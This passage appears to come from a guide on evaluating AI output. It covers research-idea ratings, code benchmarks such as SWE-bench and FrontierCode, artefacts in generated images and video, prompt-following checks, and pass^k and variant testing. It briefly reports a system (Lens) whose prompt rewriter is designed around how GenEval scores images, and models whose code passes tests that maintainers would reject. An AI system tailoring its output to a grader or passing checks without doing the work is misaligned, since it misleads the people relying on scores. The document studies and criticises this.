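| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before anyone tried the ideas, the model's scored higher than the human ones on all four measures, and the differences were statistically significant. After the ideas were tried, the model's scores fell significantly more than the human scores on all four. They ended up lower, but with only 43 projects that final difference is not significant. Counting each of the 181 reviews as a separate observation makes it significant on every measure except novelty, but reviews of the same project are not independent.

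Poor execution does not seem to explain the drop, because reviewers gave both groups of projects almost identical marks for code quality and for faithfulness to the original idea. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), Si and colleagues attribute the drop to the fact that reviewers of a finished project always consider the experimental results, while reviewers of a proposal often have to speculate. Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, so an expert's rating of an untried idea is weak evidence of how well it will work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old, and the drop could be quite different for a current model.

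Current models can do very well on tests that grade their work by running it. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, a December test from the University of California, Berkeley. Its creators took 48 published computer science papers and deleted the code for each paper's main contribution. An AI agent then had five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that performed better than the original. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the papers. Because the original researchers had already chosen the problems, the result does not show how well a model chooses what to work on.

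### Code that passes its tests

Coding benchmarks usually run automated tests on a model's program and count it as correct if it passes them all. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared these results with the opinions of four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a software project. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Nearly all the changes had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems that OpenAI has since called worn out.

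The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and METR did not tell them whether a human or a model had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human changes, so even expert reviewers are inconsistent. METR adjusted for this by counting a 68% approval rate as 100%. The models' approval rate was still about 24 percentage points below their pass rate on the automated tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed.

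Some of those changes did not fix the problem, or broke something else in ways the tests had missed. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. The models had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise a change after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults, and does not present the gap as a limit on what the models can do.

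Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to build maintainers' judgement into a benchmark, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Maintainers wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, and spent more than 40 hours on each task. The grading software runs tests on the model's change and checks that it does not alter more of the project than it should. It also runs the model's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there cannot detect the fault. A language model grades qualities such as readability. A change scores zero if it fails any criterion classed as a "blocker".

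One task shows why running the code is not enough. Claude Opus 4.8 had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, it consistently printed the first line with the new function and the rest directly. The output was correct, so no test of the program's behaviour would have failed. But if a developer later changed where the function sends its messages, the first line of each long warning would go to one place and the rest to another, a problem the maintainer had made a blocker.

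Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Some criteria concern thoroughness, such as whether the model also fixes a bug in a second place that the prompt did not mention. The new version separates the models more clearly. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0, while Kimi K3 went from 44.2% to 17.7%. In November Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison.

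A change that clears every blocker earns credit only for the criteria it meets, so it can score less than 100%. The 49.1% score therefore doesn't measure how many of the model's changes were good enough to accept. The share that cleared every blocker must be at least 49.1%, and is probably higher.

Cognition's checks also found faults in the human-written code. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution used for grading differs from the change the project accepted, and reviewers often found that the accepted version overlooked special cases. In one project, an automated check found a security hole. A maintainer's approval is better evidence than passing tests, but maintainers can still approve faulty code.

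### Choosing a grader

Maintainers have limited time, but a language model can grade thousands of answers overnight. Gudibande and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge their ChatGPT copies, and its ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers'. That made it a cheap substitute for the workers, but like them it was probably too easily swayed by style. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) summarises later research, which found that model judges vary considerably from task to task and that testers need to check them against human ratings. When reviewing scientific papers, models paid too much attention to technical validity and too little to novelty, compared with experts.

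A tester can check any grader, human or machine, by planting errors. Suppose the tester mixes 40 answers known to be wrong into a batch, and the grader accepts ten of them. The grader then catches about 75% of errors, so the tester should raise the upper limit on the model's failure rate by about a third. The planted errors should resemble the ones the model really makes, because a grader who spots crude mistakes may miss subtle ones.

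Automated tests also need checking. FrontierCode checks its tasks' scoring criteria by trying to get a passing score with a deliberately incomplete solution, which shows whether the criteria are too loose. It also uses a correct but unusual solution, which fails if the criteria are too rigid.

| Grader | Enough by itself when | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary readers | The question is what readers like or can understand | Errors of fact or reasoning in fluent text |
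| Experts | They have enough time and the source documents, and the outcome does not depend on trying something new | Small errors, and how an untried idea will turn out |
| A model judge | There are too many answers for people to grade, and the judge has agreed with experts on a sample of the same task | Errors in a persuasive style, and qualities it has not been checked on |
| Running the work | A test can capture the whole requirement, as with a formal proof | Anything the test leaves out, such as how easy code is to maintain |

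Most real tests need a combination of methods. For the lease questions, a lawyer could work out the right answers in advance, and a model judge could then compare the tested model's answers with the lawyer's, which is much easier than judging them from scratch. The lawyer would check every answer the judge rejected and a random sample of those it approved. Without the sample, no lawyer would see the wrong answers the judge had approved.

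## Inspecting generated images and video

An examiner can check a picture much as they would a lease memo, by counting the dice on a table, following a strap back to its bag, or working out where a shadow should fall. An *artefact* is a visible flaw that reveals an image or video as generated. A picture without artefacts can still be wrong, for example if it shows fifteen eggs when the prompt asked for thirteen, so the examiner has to compare it with its prompt as well as with the real world.

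### Going over a single image

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) sorts the artefacts in pictures of people into five types. The researchers drew on earlier guides and on more than 3,000 images they made with Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. It helps to enlarge the picture and look for one type at a time.

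The examiner can start with bodies, counting fingers, following each arm from shoulder to hand, and matching every hand in a group to a person. One example from Kamali and colleagues is a group picture in which a woman has an abnormally long neck. If the picture shows a well-known person, the examiner can also compare it with real photographs, because a generated face may have the wrong ear shape or lack a mole.

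Texture and style can also suggest that an image is generated. Skin may look waxy, hair too soft, and the whole scene lit like a film still. Parts of the picture may differ in sharpness, as if cut from separate photographs. These clues are weak by themselves, since photographers retouch real portraits too.

The examiner then asks how each object would work. Functional flaws include a guitar with slack strings, a woman holding a sandwich sideways, and a red backpack whose strap merges into a denim jacket. They are often away from the main subject, where a viewer has little reason to look.

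Shadows and perspective follow rules that an examiner can check with a ruler. A line from a point on a shadow through the part of the object that casts it leads towards the light. If there is only one light, all such lines should run parallel or meet at one point, possibly outside the frame. An examiner can also check reflections. In one Stable Diffusion image, a woman's reflection doesn't fit the direction she is facing. But some real photographs also look wrong, because a fish-eye lens bends straight lines.

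Kamali and colleagues count garbled writing, such as the meaningless text on one woman's shirt, as a functional flaw. Spelling errors now give away fewer images. Several of the models compared in *LLaDA-Image* (2026) score above 0.9 out of 1 for rendering long passages. The examiner should therefore also check whether the words make sense where they appear, for example whether a street sign is in the right language for the place.

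The last details to check are social and cultural. In a Firefly picture of Ukrainian servicemen, the men wear white shirts and hats that are not usually part of the uniform, and the flags on their clothes don't match. Another picture shows two Japanese businessmen hugging at work, which is unlikely but possible. An odd scene is a good reason to look up the event, but it doesn't show that the picture is fake.

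Many viewers seem to check anatomy and neglect function. Kamali and colleagues annotated the 218 generated images that had been hardest for viewers to identify, and found functional flaws in 59% of them, anatomical flaws in 51%, stylistic flaws in 39%, violations of physics in 9% and social or cultural oddities in 6%. But when viewers explained why they thought an image was generated, 61% of their comments mentioned anatomy and only 21% mentioned function. The comparison is rough, because GPT-3.5 sorted the comments and they covered more than those 218 images.

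### How long people need to look

In 2024, Kamali and colleagues tested how well people can spot generated images by putting 450 of them on a public website with 149 real photographs. They had chosen generated images whose origin was not obvious at first glance. In the main phase, 37,568 people made 539,749 judgements and were right about 76% of the time on generated images and 74% on real ones. These averages exclude the 72 images that more than 90% of viewers had judged correctly.

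After a participant had judged five images, the site showed each further image for a randomly chosen time. Because the times were random, the differences in performance between them are good evidence that looking longer helps.

| Viewing time | Correct judgements of generated images | Generated images that fewer than half of viewers identified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 43% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 30% |
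| 10 seconds | 80% | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | 17% |
| Unlimited | 82% | 17% |

Accuracy on real photographs also rose from 72% to 77% in the first five seconds, but then levelled off. For some generated images, the change was much larger than average. Only 27% of people correctly identified one such image as generated after one second, but 70% did after 20 seconds.

Accuracy rose most on images with functional flaws, by 18 percentage points when viewers had unlimited time instead of one second, compared with 11 points for images with anatomical or stylistic flaws. Many images had more than one type of flaw, so the extra gain may not come entirely from the functional ones. Still, it makes sense that viewers need time to notice a flaw like a lopsided tennis racket, and only 54% identified the image that contained one.

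A later experiment was much less encouraging. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 people to judge sets of 20 pictures drawn from a pool of 120. They were right about 54% of the time, with 52% on generated images and 56% on real ones. Quick decisions were close to chance, and correct answers became more common than wrong ones only after about 15 seconds. Because participants chose how long to look, and careful people may take longer, this pattern doesn't prove that more time would have helped those who answered quickly.

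Newer software could explain part of the gap between the two experiments. Pavão used Midjourney v7, while Kamali and colleagues used versions 5 and 6 along with the other two generators. Realism appears to have continued to improve. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators gave OpenAI's GPT Image 1 an average of 4.98 out of 10 for real-world fidelity and GPT Image 2 an average of 8.80. Such a large difference makes it risky to apply accuracy figures from 2024 to current images, although the annotators were rating fidelity rather than trying to detect generated images.

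The choice of images also affects the results. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic images, reasoning that people who share generated pictures do the same. Kamali and colleagues also selected their images, then measured the effect of that selection by generating 482 new ones from 39 of their prompts and keeping them all. The hand-picked images were harder to identify as generated than 84% of the new ones.

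Both teams selected the images they showed, so selection can explain the gap only if Pavão's team was stricter. The images also differed in subject. Pavão used simple pictures of one man or woman, with prompts taken from the captions of the real photographs, so viewers could not identify the generated ones by an unlikely scene. Showing the same viewers unselected images from old and new generators, made from the same prompts, could separate these explanations.

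The prompt also affects how easily people can spot a fake. Moeßner and Adel (2024), in *Human vs. AI*, showed 200 people images made from three-word prompts and from captions of about ten words. People identified 74% of the images made from short prompts and 85% of those made from captions, perhaps because a detailed prompt takes the model further from its training images. Someone testing an image model should therefore include detailed scenes with several people, and should inspect every image the model produces. A gallery of the best results shows what the model can do when a person selects the images, rather than what it usually does.

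### Does the image match its prompt?

To test whether a picture shows what the user requested, the examiner should list the prompt's requirements before seeing the picture, then check them one by one. Numbering each object in the picture makes counting more reliable. Asking viewers whether the picture looks real does not test whether it matches the request.

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) automates this inspection for simple prompts. Its 553 prompts ask for one or two objects, a count of two to four, a colour, a relative position, or two objects in different colours. An object detector, a program that finds things in a picture and draws a box around each, does most of the checking. For "a photo of three apples", it counts the apple boxes. For positions, the software compares the centres of two boxes. For colours, it cuts out the object, replaces the background with grey,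 and has another model choose the most likely colour. An image passes only if everything the prompt asks for is correct.

GenEval's verdicts matched those of human annotators 83% of the time, while the annotators matched one another 88%. Its detector made errors on overlapping objects and clip art. The image models of 2023 made far more errors than the detector, with best scores of 15% for positioning objects and 35% for giving two objects the right colours.

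Recent models do much better. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports scores of 85% for positions, 71% for two coloured objects and 78% for counting. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) puts the overall score of recent models at about 0.90, up from 0.61 in 2023.

When an image fails an automated check, the mistake may be the detector's. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem *benchmark drift*, in which image models improve while the program that judges them stays the same. It reports that the original GenEval agreed well with human judgement when it was released but has since drifted far from it. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 41 images that GenEval had failed for showing the wrong number of objects and judged 35 of them correct. GPT-5.5 can miscount too, so a person should settle such disagreements.

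Developers can also tailor a system to the test that scores it. *Lens* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that rewrites GenEval's prompts before the image model sees them. The instructions describe how GenEval scores images and call for prompts that are easy to draw in a way GenEval "can verify". The score therefore measures the image model together with a rewriter designed for this test. Ordinary users may not have that rewriter, and their results may not be as good as the score suggests.

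GenOlympiad looks for tasks that current models still fail. It has 801 prompts for images such as a compass needle that points at the setting sun, or 23 dice that add up to 131. Simple questions come first, and an image that fails any of them scores zero. For most of the harder requirements, software draws boxes or lines on the picture, another model checks that they are in the right place, and a fixed program does the counting or geometry. If the software can't locate the objects, it drops the task for that image model, so the graded tasks differ slightly between models.

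The best image model, Google's Nano Banana Pro, met every requirement in 23.9% of its scored tasks. GPT-Image-2.5 did so in 14.9%, or in 33.0% when a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the prompts first. GPT-6 Astra, which drew by writing code, reached 40.5%, but its pictures looked less attractive.

| Share of tasks with every requirement met | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-Image-2.5 with rewritten prompts | GPT-6 Astra, by writing code |
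|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out something the prompt leaves unstated | 38.1% | 6.5% | 55.8% | 58.4% |
| Text | 41.5% | 30.4% | 62.2% | 65.4% |
| Quantities and precise measurements | 17.1% | 13.2% | 24.3% | 40.8% |
| Space and perspective | 11.2% | 18.4% | 12.5% | 26.7% |
| All tasks | 23.9% | 14.9% | 33.0% | 40.5% |

Rewriting the prompt helps locate the failure. A language model can work out that 23 dice total 131 if sixteen show six and seven show five, and then specify those faces in the prompt. The large gain on such tasks suggests that GPT-Image-2.5 could often draw the answer but had not worked it out. Rewriting did not help with space and perspective, so the difficulty there probably lies in the drawing.

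These scores are low, but Hu and colleagues chose the prompts for their difficulty, and a user who wants a picture of a kitchen will get much better results. Annotators in *Qwen-Image-Bench* gave GPT Image 2 an average of 8.96 out of 10 for following that benchmark's prompts, but the same model met every requirement in only 10.2% of the tasks in GenOlympiad. Someone who had seen only the Qwen-Image-Bench score could easily trust the model with a diagram that has to be exactly right.

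### Editing the same image repeatedly

An image that matches its prompt can stop matching as the user edits it. Many image models compress the picture into a smaller set of numbers, regenerate it with the requested change, and expand the result. This can slightly change areas the user never mentioned. If the next edit starts from that copy, the differences carry over and more may appear. A face can gradually turn into someone else's, even though each version looks much like the one before.

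To test for this, the examiner can start with a picture that contains a face, a line of text and a known number of objects, and request ten small edits one at a time. Each edit should change something other than the face, the text or the number of objects, such as the colour of a cup. After each edit, the examiner compares the rest of the picture with the original, because a comparison with the previous version would miss gradual changes.

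Two controls help explain any damage. Requesting all ten edits in one message shows whether the damage comes from repetition or from the edits themselves. Asking ten times for an unchanged copy shows how much regenerating the picture degrades it.

Testing only single edits can make an editing model look more reliable than it is. If each edit had an independent 5% chance of damaging something that should have stayed the same, the chance of completing ten edits without damage would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Real errors may not be independent, since one distorted area can lead to another, so running the whole sequence is better than calculating the result from single edits.

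### Why smooth motion can hide broken physics

Generated video can also fail by showing motion that breaks physical laws. Motion looks smooth when each frame differs only slightly from the one before, but physical laws also constrain frames that are far apart. A ball dropped from rest covers a distance proportional to the square of the time, so after half the fall time it should have covered a quarter of the distance. At a constant speed, it would have covered half. Both motions can look smooth, so a viewer who is not checking for the difference may accept either.

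*WorldBench* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of error in several video models. A ball would follow a realistic-looking curve but accelerate at the wrong rate. The same measuring method gave 9.78 metres per second squared for real videos of falling objects, close to the true value of 9.81, so poor measurement is unlikely to explain the errors.

In *Physion-Eval*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) suggest two likely causes. Training rewards a model for reconstructing how a video looks, without enforcing physical rules. Internet video also contains many common movements and film edits, but relatively few clear demonstrations of physical events such as one object striking another.

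Five models, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 Fast, continued real videos from the first frame and a caption. The real videos showed clear physical processes, such as ice melting or someone pouring water. Ninety people with science or engineering degrees then looked for glitches in the generated videos. Two of them examined each video independently, with slow-motion playback, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements.

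The annotators found at least one glitch in 83.3% of third-person videos and 93.5% of first-person ones. In third-person videos, the rate ranged from 73.8% for Kling 2.5 to 93.1% for Hailuo 2.3. Materials often changed in impossible ways, such as a piece of ice growing larger as it melted. In first-person videos, objects often appeared or vanished without a cause. The rates would probably be lower for videos with little physical action, such as a person talking.

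These percentages come only from generated videos, so we can't tell from them how often the same experts would have marked a glitch in real footage. A second experiment made that comparison with sixteen untrained viewers, who judged an equal mixture of real clips and generated clips with clear glitches. The share of clips they called realistic was 25 to 37 percentage points lower for generated third-person videos than for real ones, and 48 to 62 points lower for first-person videos. A perfect judge would have shown a difference of 100 points, so the viewers noticed many of the glitches but also missed many. The best AI judges did worse, with differences of 19 and 10 points.

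A viewer can inspect a clip more closely by playing it several times and following one object each time. Useful checks include whether an object looks the same after passing behind another, whether liquids keep their volume, and whether anything moves before something pushes it.

### Measuring the motion

Some physical errors are too small to see but easy to measure. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 40 tasks built around relationships that can be checked without knowing the true scale of the scene. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees over level ground should rise to a quarter of the distance it travels. Software can measure both lengths in pixels without knowing the ball's size or starting speed. Two pendulums of the same length should have the same period even if one weight is heavier, and software can compare the periods by counting frames.

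Eight models each made four videos per task, 1,280 in all. A language model that can read images first checked whether objects stayed consistent and the event was visible. Tracking software then measured positions, angles and times. The visual check made up 15% of the score and the physics 85%, but the physics counted only if the video scored at least 80 out of 100 on the visual check.

Seedance 2.5 came first with an average of 57.76 out of 100, followed by MiniMax-H3 with 54.89. A video can earn partial marks for being close, so Seedance's average isn't the percentage of videos it got right. In one pendulum task, a 20% error halves the score for that measurement.

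The free-fall task shows how much a visual check can miss. Every video passed the visual check, yet the average score was only 26.61. The check must have contributed between 12 and 15 points, which implies a physics score of roughly 14 to 17 out of 100. A model's success on one physical task is also poor evidence that it will succeed on another. All eight models scored above 93 on a task about water finding the same level in connected containers, but none scored above 15 on one about the melting of ice with a stone inside.

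Gao and colleagues tested their measurements on 480 simple animations that obeyed the physical rules, and these scored 97.53 on average. On pairs of generated videos, which are messier, the software's ranking agreed with a human annotator's 52% of the time, while two human annotators agreed 57% of the time. The measurements are useful for finding particular errors, but small differences in score between models may not be meaningful.

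Comparing a generated video with real footage of the same experiment requires no separate formula for each task. Physics-IQ does this with 66 filmed experiments, checking where, when and how strongly things move. But the method depends heavily on the quality of the prompts and footage. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found unclear prompts for 69 of Physics-IQ's 198 test videos, and movement unrelated to the experiment in 59.

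One prompt described a tennis ball rolling out of a pipe towards a rubber duck, but did not give the ball's speed. A model could make the ball stop before it reached the duck without breaking any law of physics, but its video would not match the film. The corrected prompt specifies that the ball hits the duck. Rädsch and colleagues also adapted the prompts to each model's guidelines, removed the stray movement from the comparison, and gave every video equal weight in the score.

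With these changes, Wan 2.2 fell from first to third among six models, and P-Video fell from fourth to last. Better prompts raised every model's score except Wan 2.2's. Removing the stray movement from the comparison also hurt Wan 2.2 the most. Part of its original lead probably came from faults in the test. Equal weighting did not change the ranking. The researchers also noticed that Sora 2 did notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025, which is a good reason to record the date of a test as well as the model's name.

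### When no flaw is visible

An image or video can pass all these checks and still be generated. For 17% of the generated images in Kamali and colleagues' experiment, fewer than half of viewers recognized the image as generated, even with unlimited time. A person who wants to deceive can also make many versions and publish only the most convincing one.

Participants who had 20 seconds caught 82% of generated images and wrongly suspected about 23% of real ones. Given 1,000 pictures, half of them generated, a viewer this accurate would accept about 385 real pictures and 90 generated ones, so almost one in five accepted pictures would be generated. If only 50 of the 1,000 were generated, the viewer would suspect about 260 pictures, and roughly 84% of those would be real.

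Pointing to a specific flaw doesn't prove that an image is generated. In 63% of the cases where Moeßner and Adel's participants mistook a real photograph for a generated one, they named a particular area that had influenced them. A visual inspection test should therefore include unlabelled real photographs of similar scenes, to measure how often the examiner finds flaws that aren't there.

Detection software can help, but Kamali and colleagues cite research in which cropping and compressing images, as social media sites often do, made some detectors barely better than guessing. Evidence from outside the picture is usually stronger. Kamali and colleagues checked details such as the photographer, publisher and date to confirm that their 149 photographs were real. For a news picture, an examiner can also look for the earliest published copy and for other people's photographs of the same event.

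## Repeating a question and changing details that should not matter

To find out how often a prompt produces a faulty memo or picture, the examiner has to run it repeatedly, then run slightly changed versions of it. Most research of this kind uses questions with short, known answers so that software can grade thousands of responses without anyone reading them.

### One right answer or every answer right

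Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly with probability *p* on each attempt, independently of its other attempts. Three measures describe its results:

| Measure | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | The chance that a single attempt is right (ordinary accuracy) | *p* |
| pass@k | The chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right | 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ |
| pass^k | The chance that all *k* attempts are right | *p*ᵏ |

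To score a whole test, the tester calculates the measure for each question and averages the results. Using the model's average accuracy in the formulas instead can give a badly wrong figure, because two models with the same average may fail in different ways.

An erratic model and a steady one can both be right 90% of the time. The erratic model has a 10% chance of failing any question on each attempt, so its pass@4 is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%, and its pass^4 is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The steady model always fails the same tenth of the questions and gets the rest right, so its pass@4 and pass^4 are both 90%. A tester who asks each question once can't tell the models apart, because both score about 90%.

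A user of the erratic model can ask three times and take the majority answer, which will be right about 97% of the time. With the steady model, asking again repeats the same mistake, and the agreement may make the user more confident in it. But steady failures are easier to plan around. A firm that runs the same 50 checks every night can test them once, give the five that fail to a person, and rely on the model for the other 45. With the erratic model, at least one check would go wrong on more than 99% of nights, and nobody could predict which.

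Pass@k became common through OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, a model that wrote programs. Codex solved 28.8% of the paper's programming problems with one attempt each, and 70.2% when one success in 100 attempts was enough. Pass@k is a sensible score for such a model if automated tests can identify a program that works. A tenant who gets four different notice dates has no such test, so a high pass@4 is little help. Pass^k comes from τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of its tasks on a single attempt, and its chance of completing the same retail task in all eight attempts was below 25%.

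To estimate pass^k for a question, a tester can run it more than *k* times and calculate the share of possible groups of *k* rollouts that contain only right answers. For example, six rollouts can form 15 groups of four. If five of the six rollouts are right, five of the 15 groups contain only right answers, so the estimated pass^4 is one third. The estimated pass@4 is 100%, since every group contains at least one right answer.

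Each rollout should start a new conversation so that the model can't copy its earlier answer. Some software also lets the tester turn off random token sampling, which makes the rollouts nearly identical. Their agreement is then no evidence of how consistently a product that leaves random sampling on would answer.

### Building variants

Repeating a question can't expose a model that has memorised it or happens to handle its phrasing well. To detect this, the tester needs *variants*, which change the question's wording, numbers or objects but keep its structure and difficulty. *Brittleness* is failure caused by a change that should not matter to someone who has the ability.

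A tester can write several variants of the lease question about when the tenant must give notice. The simplest variants change the names of the landlord and tenant or reword the question. Another uses different dates, which change the answer but not the method of finding it. The tester can also move the notice clause to a later page or add an irrelevant clause about parking.

Altering a rule, unlike altering an irrelevant detail, can change the correct answer. Suppose most leases count notice from the day the landlord receives it, and the tester rewrites the clause to count from the day the tenant posts it. A model that still gives the usual answer is probably relying on what leases normally contain. Testers should keep these results separate from those for ordinary variants, since an unfamiliar rule may be harder for a lawyer too, just as most people find it harder to add in base 9.

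Psychologists have long made two versions of the same test, called *parallel forms*, and expected a person to score about the same on both. Language models are often less consistent. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research that applies psychological tests to models, reports that small changes in wording, syntax or the order of the options can systematically shift their answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that changing the surface form of questions from the MMLU benchmark lowered the accuracy of six models by an average of 7.0 percentage points, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics.

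The paper takes this as evidence that the models partly relied on familiar patterns. That is plausible, because the paper also found signs of contamination in 13.8% of the questions. But the answer to a legal question often depends on its exact wording, so rewording may have made some questions harder or changed the right answer. A drop in accuracy on those questions would not be evidence of brittleness.

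A tester who changes a question's details can easily change its difficulty by accident. If a tenant has to give six months' notice to leave on 31 October, the notice is due by 30 April. If the tester changes the leaving date to 31 August 2028, the notice is due by 29 February, because 2028 is a leap year, and the question now also tests knowledge of the calendar. A tester can catch many of these changes by writing out the solutions to both versions and comparing the steps. Having a program calculate the new answers also helps, since people make mistakes when they produce many variants.

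The best way to check that two versions of a question are equally easy is to give them to people, with each person seeing only one version. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes ReliabilityBench, for which 189 people in the United States and Britain answered questions that the models also answered. The benchmark has 27 prompt variations of each question, and a success rate for the question itself would not show that all 27 are equally easy. Small groups of people would not be enough, because the tester would need about 140 independent answers to each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in human accuracy from 95% to 85%.

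When that many people aren't available, several variants are better than one. If a model does worse on one variant out of ten, the tester should look for a flaw in that variant before attributing the drop to the model. If the model does well on a published original and clearly worse on all ten variants, either it has seen the original or the tester has made every variant harder in the same way.

### Alice's brother and Oliver's kiwis

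One of the best-known tests of this kind is to work out how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters. The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is also his sister. In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) gave models four versions of the problem, repeating each one 60 times with every style of prompt.

GPT-4 was right nearly every time when the question gave four brothers and one sister, but almost always wrong when it gave four sisters and one brother. The result was the same whether the prompt asked for careful thinking, a normal answer or only the number. Sixty trials are enough to rule out luck as the cause of a difference this large. They are too few to prove that a model never fails, since by the 3/*n* rule even a perfect run would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 5%. Someone who had tried only the first version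 would have thought GPT-4 could reliably solve the problem.

The versions differ both in the numbers and in whether the brothers or the sisters come first, so it isn't clear which change caused the model to fail. Neither change should matter to a person who understands families.

Nezhurina and colleagues used three control questions to help locate the failure. They kept the sentence about Alice's family but asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers Alice's sister has, or how many girls there are in total. They chose the numbers so that the right answers matched those of the original versions. The question about girls needs the same sum as the original, *M* + 1. The models handled all three questions, so they could read the sentence, add the numbers and treat Alice as a girl. But they often failed to count Alice among her brother's sisters.

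On the versions that models usually failed, the most common answer was wrong, so a majority vote would have made the error more consistent. The models also gave persuasive explanations for their wrong answers. But when a model answered correctly, its reasoning was usually correct too, and the paper doesn't conclude that the models couldn't reason at all. A single puzzle about a family would be weak evidence for a broad claim about reasoning, but the same swings appeared with other problems built in the same way.

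GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published later in 2024, applied the idea to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers and made 50 versions of each, which produced 50 parallel tests of 100 questions.

Scores varied from test to test, by more than 12 points for Google's small Gemma 2 9B model. Chance could produce a spread that wide even if the model were not brittle. A model with a 79% chance of answering each question correctly, about Gemma's average, would typically score some 18 points higher on the best of 50 such tests than on the worst. A comparison with the original questions is more informative. Gemma scored 87% on those, 8 points above its average on the new versions, while GPT-4o scored about 95% on both. Contamination could explain Gemma's drop, but so could harder arithmetic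 in the new versions.

Adding an irrelevant detail that looked relevant had the largest effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted those five and answered 185. Additions like this lowered accuracy by about 32 points for GPT-4o and about 65 for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model.

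School problems rarely include details that the solution doesn't use, so a pupil might also suspect that the small kiwis shouldn't be counted. Mirzadeh and colleagues had no human results showing how many people make this mistake. Still, a competent adult would seldom subtract the small kiwis, and a drop of 32 points is hard to explain by ambiguity alone.

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, did better, but the changes still affected them. The irrelevant details lowered the score of OpenAI's o1-preview by 17.5 points. Nezhurina and colleagues also found that o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did much better on some versions of the Alice problem than on others. These were early reasoning models. Both tests have been public for about two years, so a right answer from a current model might reflect training on the puzzle or on discussions of it. New questions provide more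 useful evidence about current models.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues designed their November 2026 benchmark, the source of the coffee-mug picture, to test repetition and variants together. They started with elementary mistakes that people had shared on social media and assembled 500 pilot prompts. Many of these required several skills, which made failures hard to explain, so they divided the tasks into 23 narrow abilities and wrote new questions that each required only one.

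The finished exam has 544 prompts covering 20 of these abilities, grouped into 136 families of four: an original, or *seed*, and three variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). In one seed, the model is shown a neon sign and must give the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. Of the 544 prompts, 316 include an image and 228 are text only (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Google has published 112 prompts and keeps the other 432 private to limit contamination.

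The researchers ran 18 models six times on each prompt, without web search or the ability to run code. The top five had a pass@1 of 96% to 98%, but their average on the exam's main measure, *family pass^4*, was only 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra came first. Claude Fable 5.2, just outside the top five, scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

Faisal defines family pass^4 as requiring four right answers to each of the four prompts in a family, or 16 in all. The published scores support this definition over the other possible one, which requires only one right answer to each prompt. If only four answers counted, a model that got 4% of its answers wrong could have an error in at most 16% of families, so it would score at least 84%. One of the top five scored 80.5%, too low for that definition even after allowing for rounding.

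Requiring 16 right answers is very strict. An erratic model with 99% accuracy would get all 16 right for only 85% of families, and it would need about 99.7% accuracy to reach 95%. A family pass^4 score therefore can't be compared with an ordinary pass^4 score, or with a score from families of a different size.

The strictness helps show how the models fail. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. If its errors had been scattered at random, its chance of 16 right answers would have been 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%. It scored 92.4%, so its errors must have been bunched together, which makes Astra much closer to the steady model than to the erratic one. About 72 of its 3,264 answers were wrong, and they lost it the equivalent of roughly ten families, or about seven wrong answers for each family lost.

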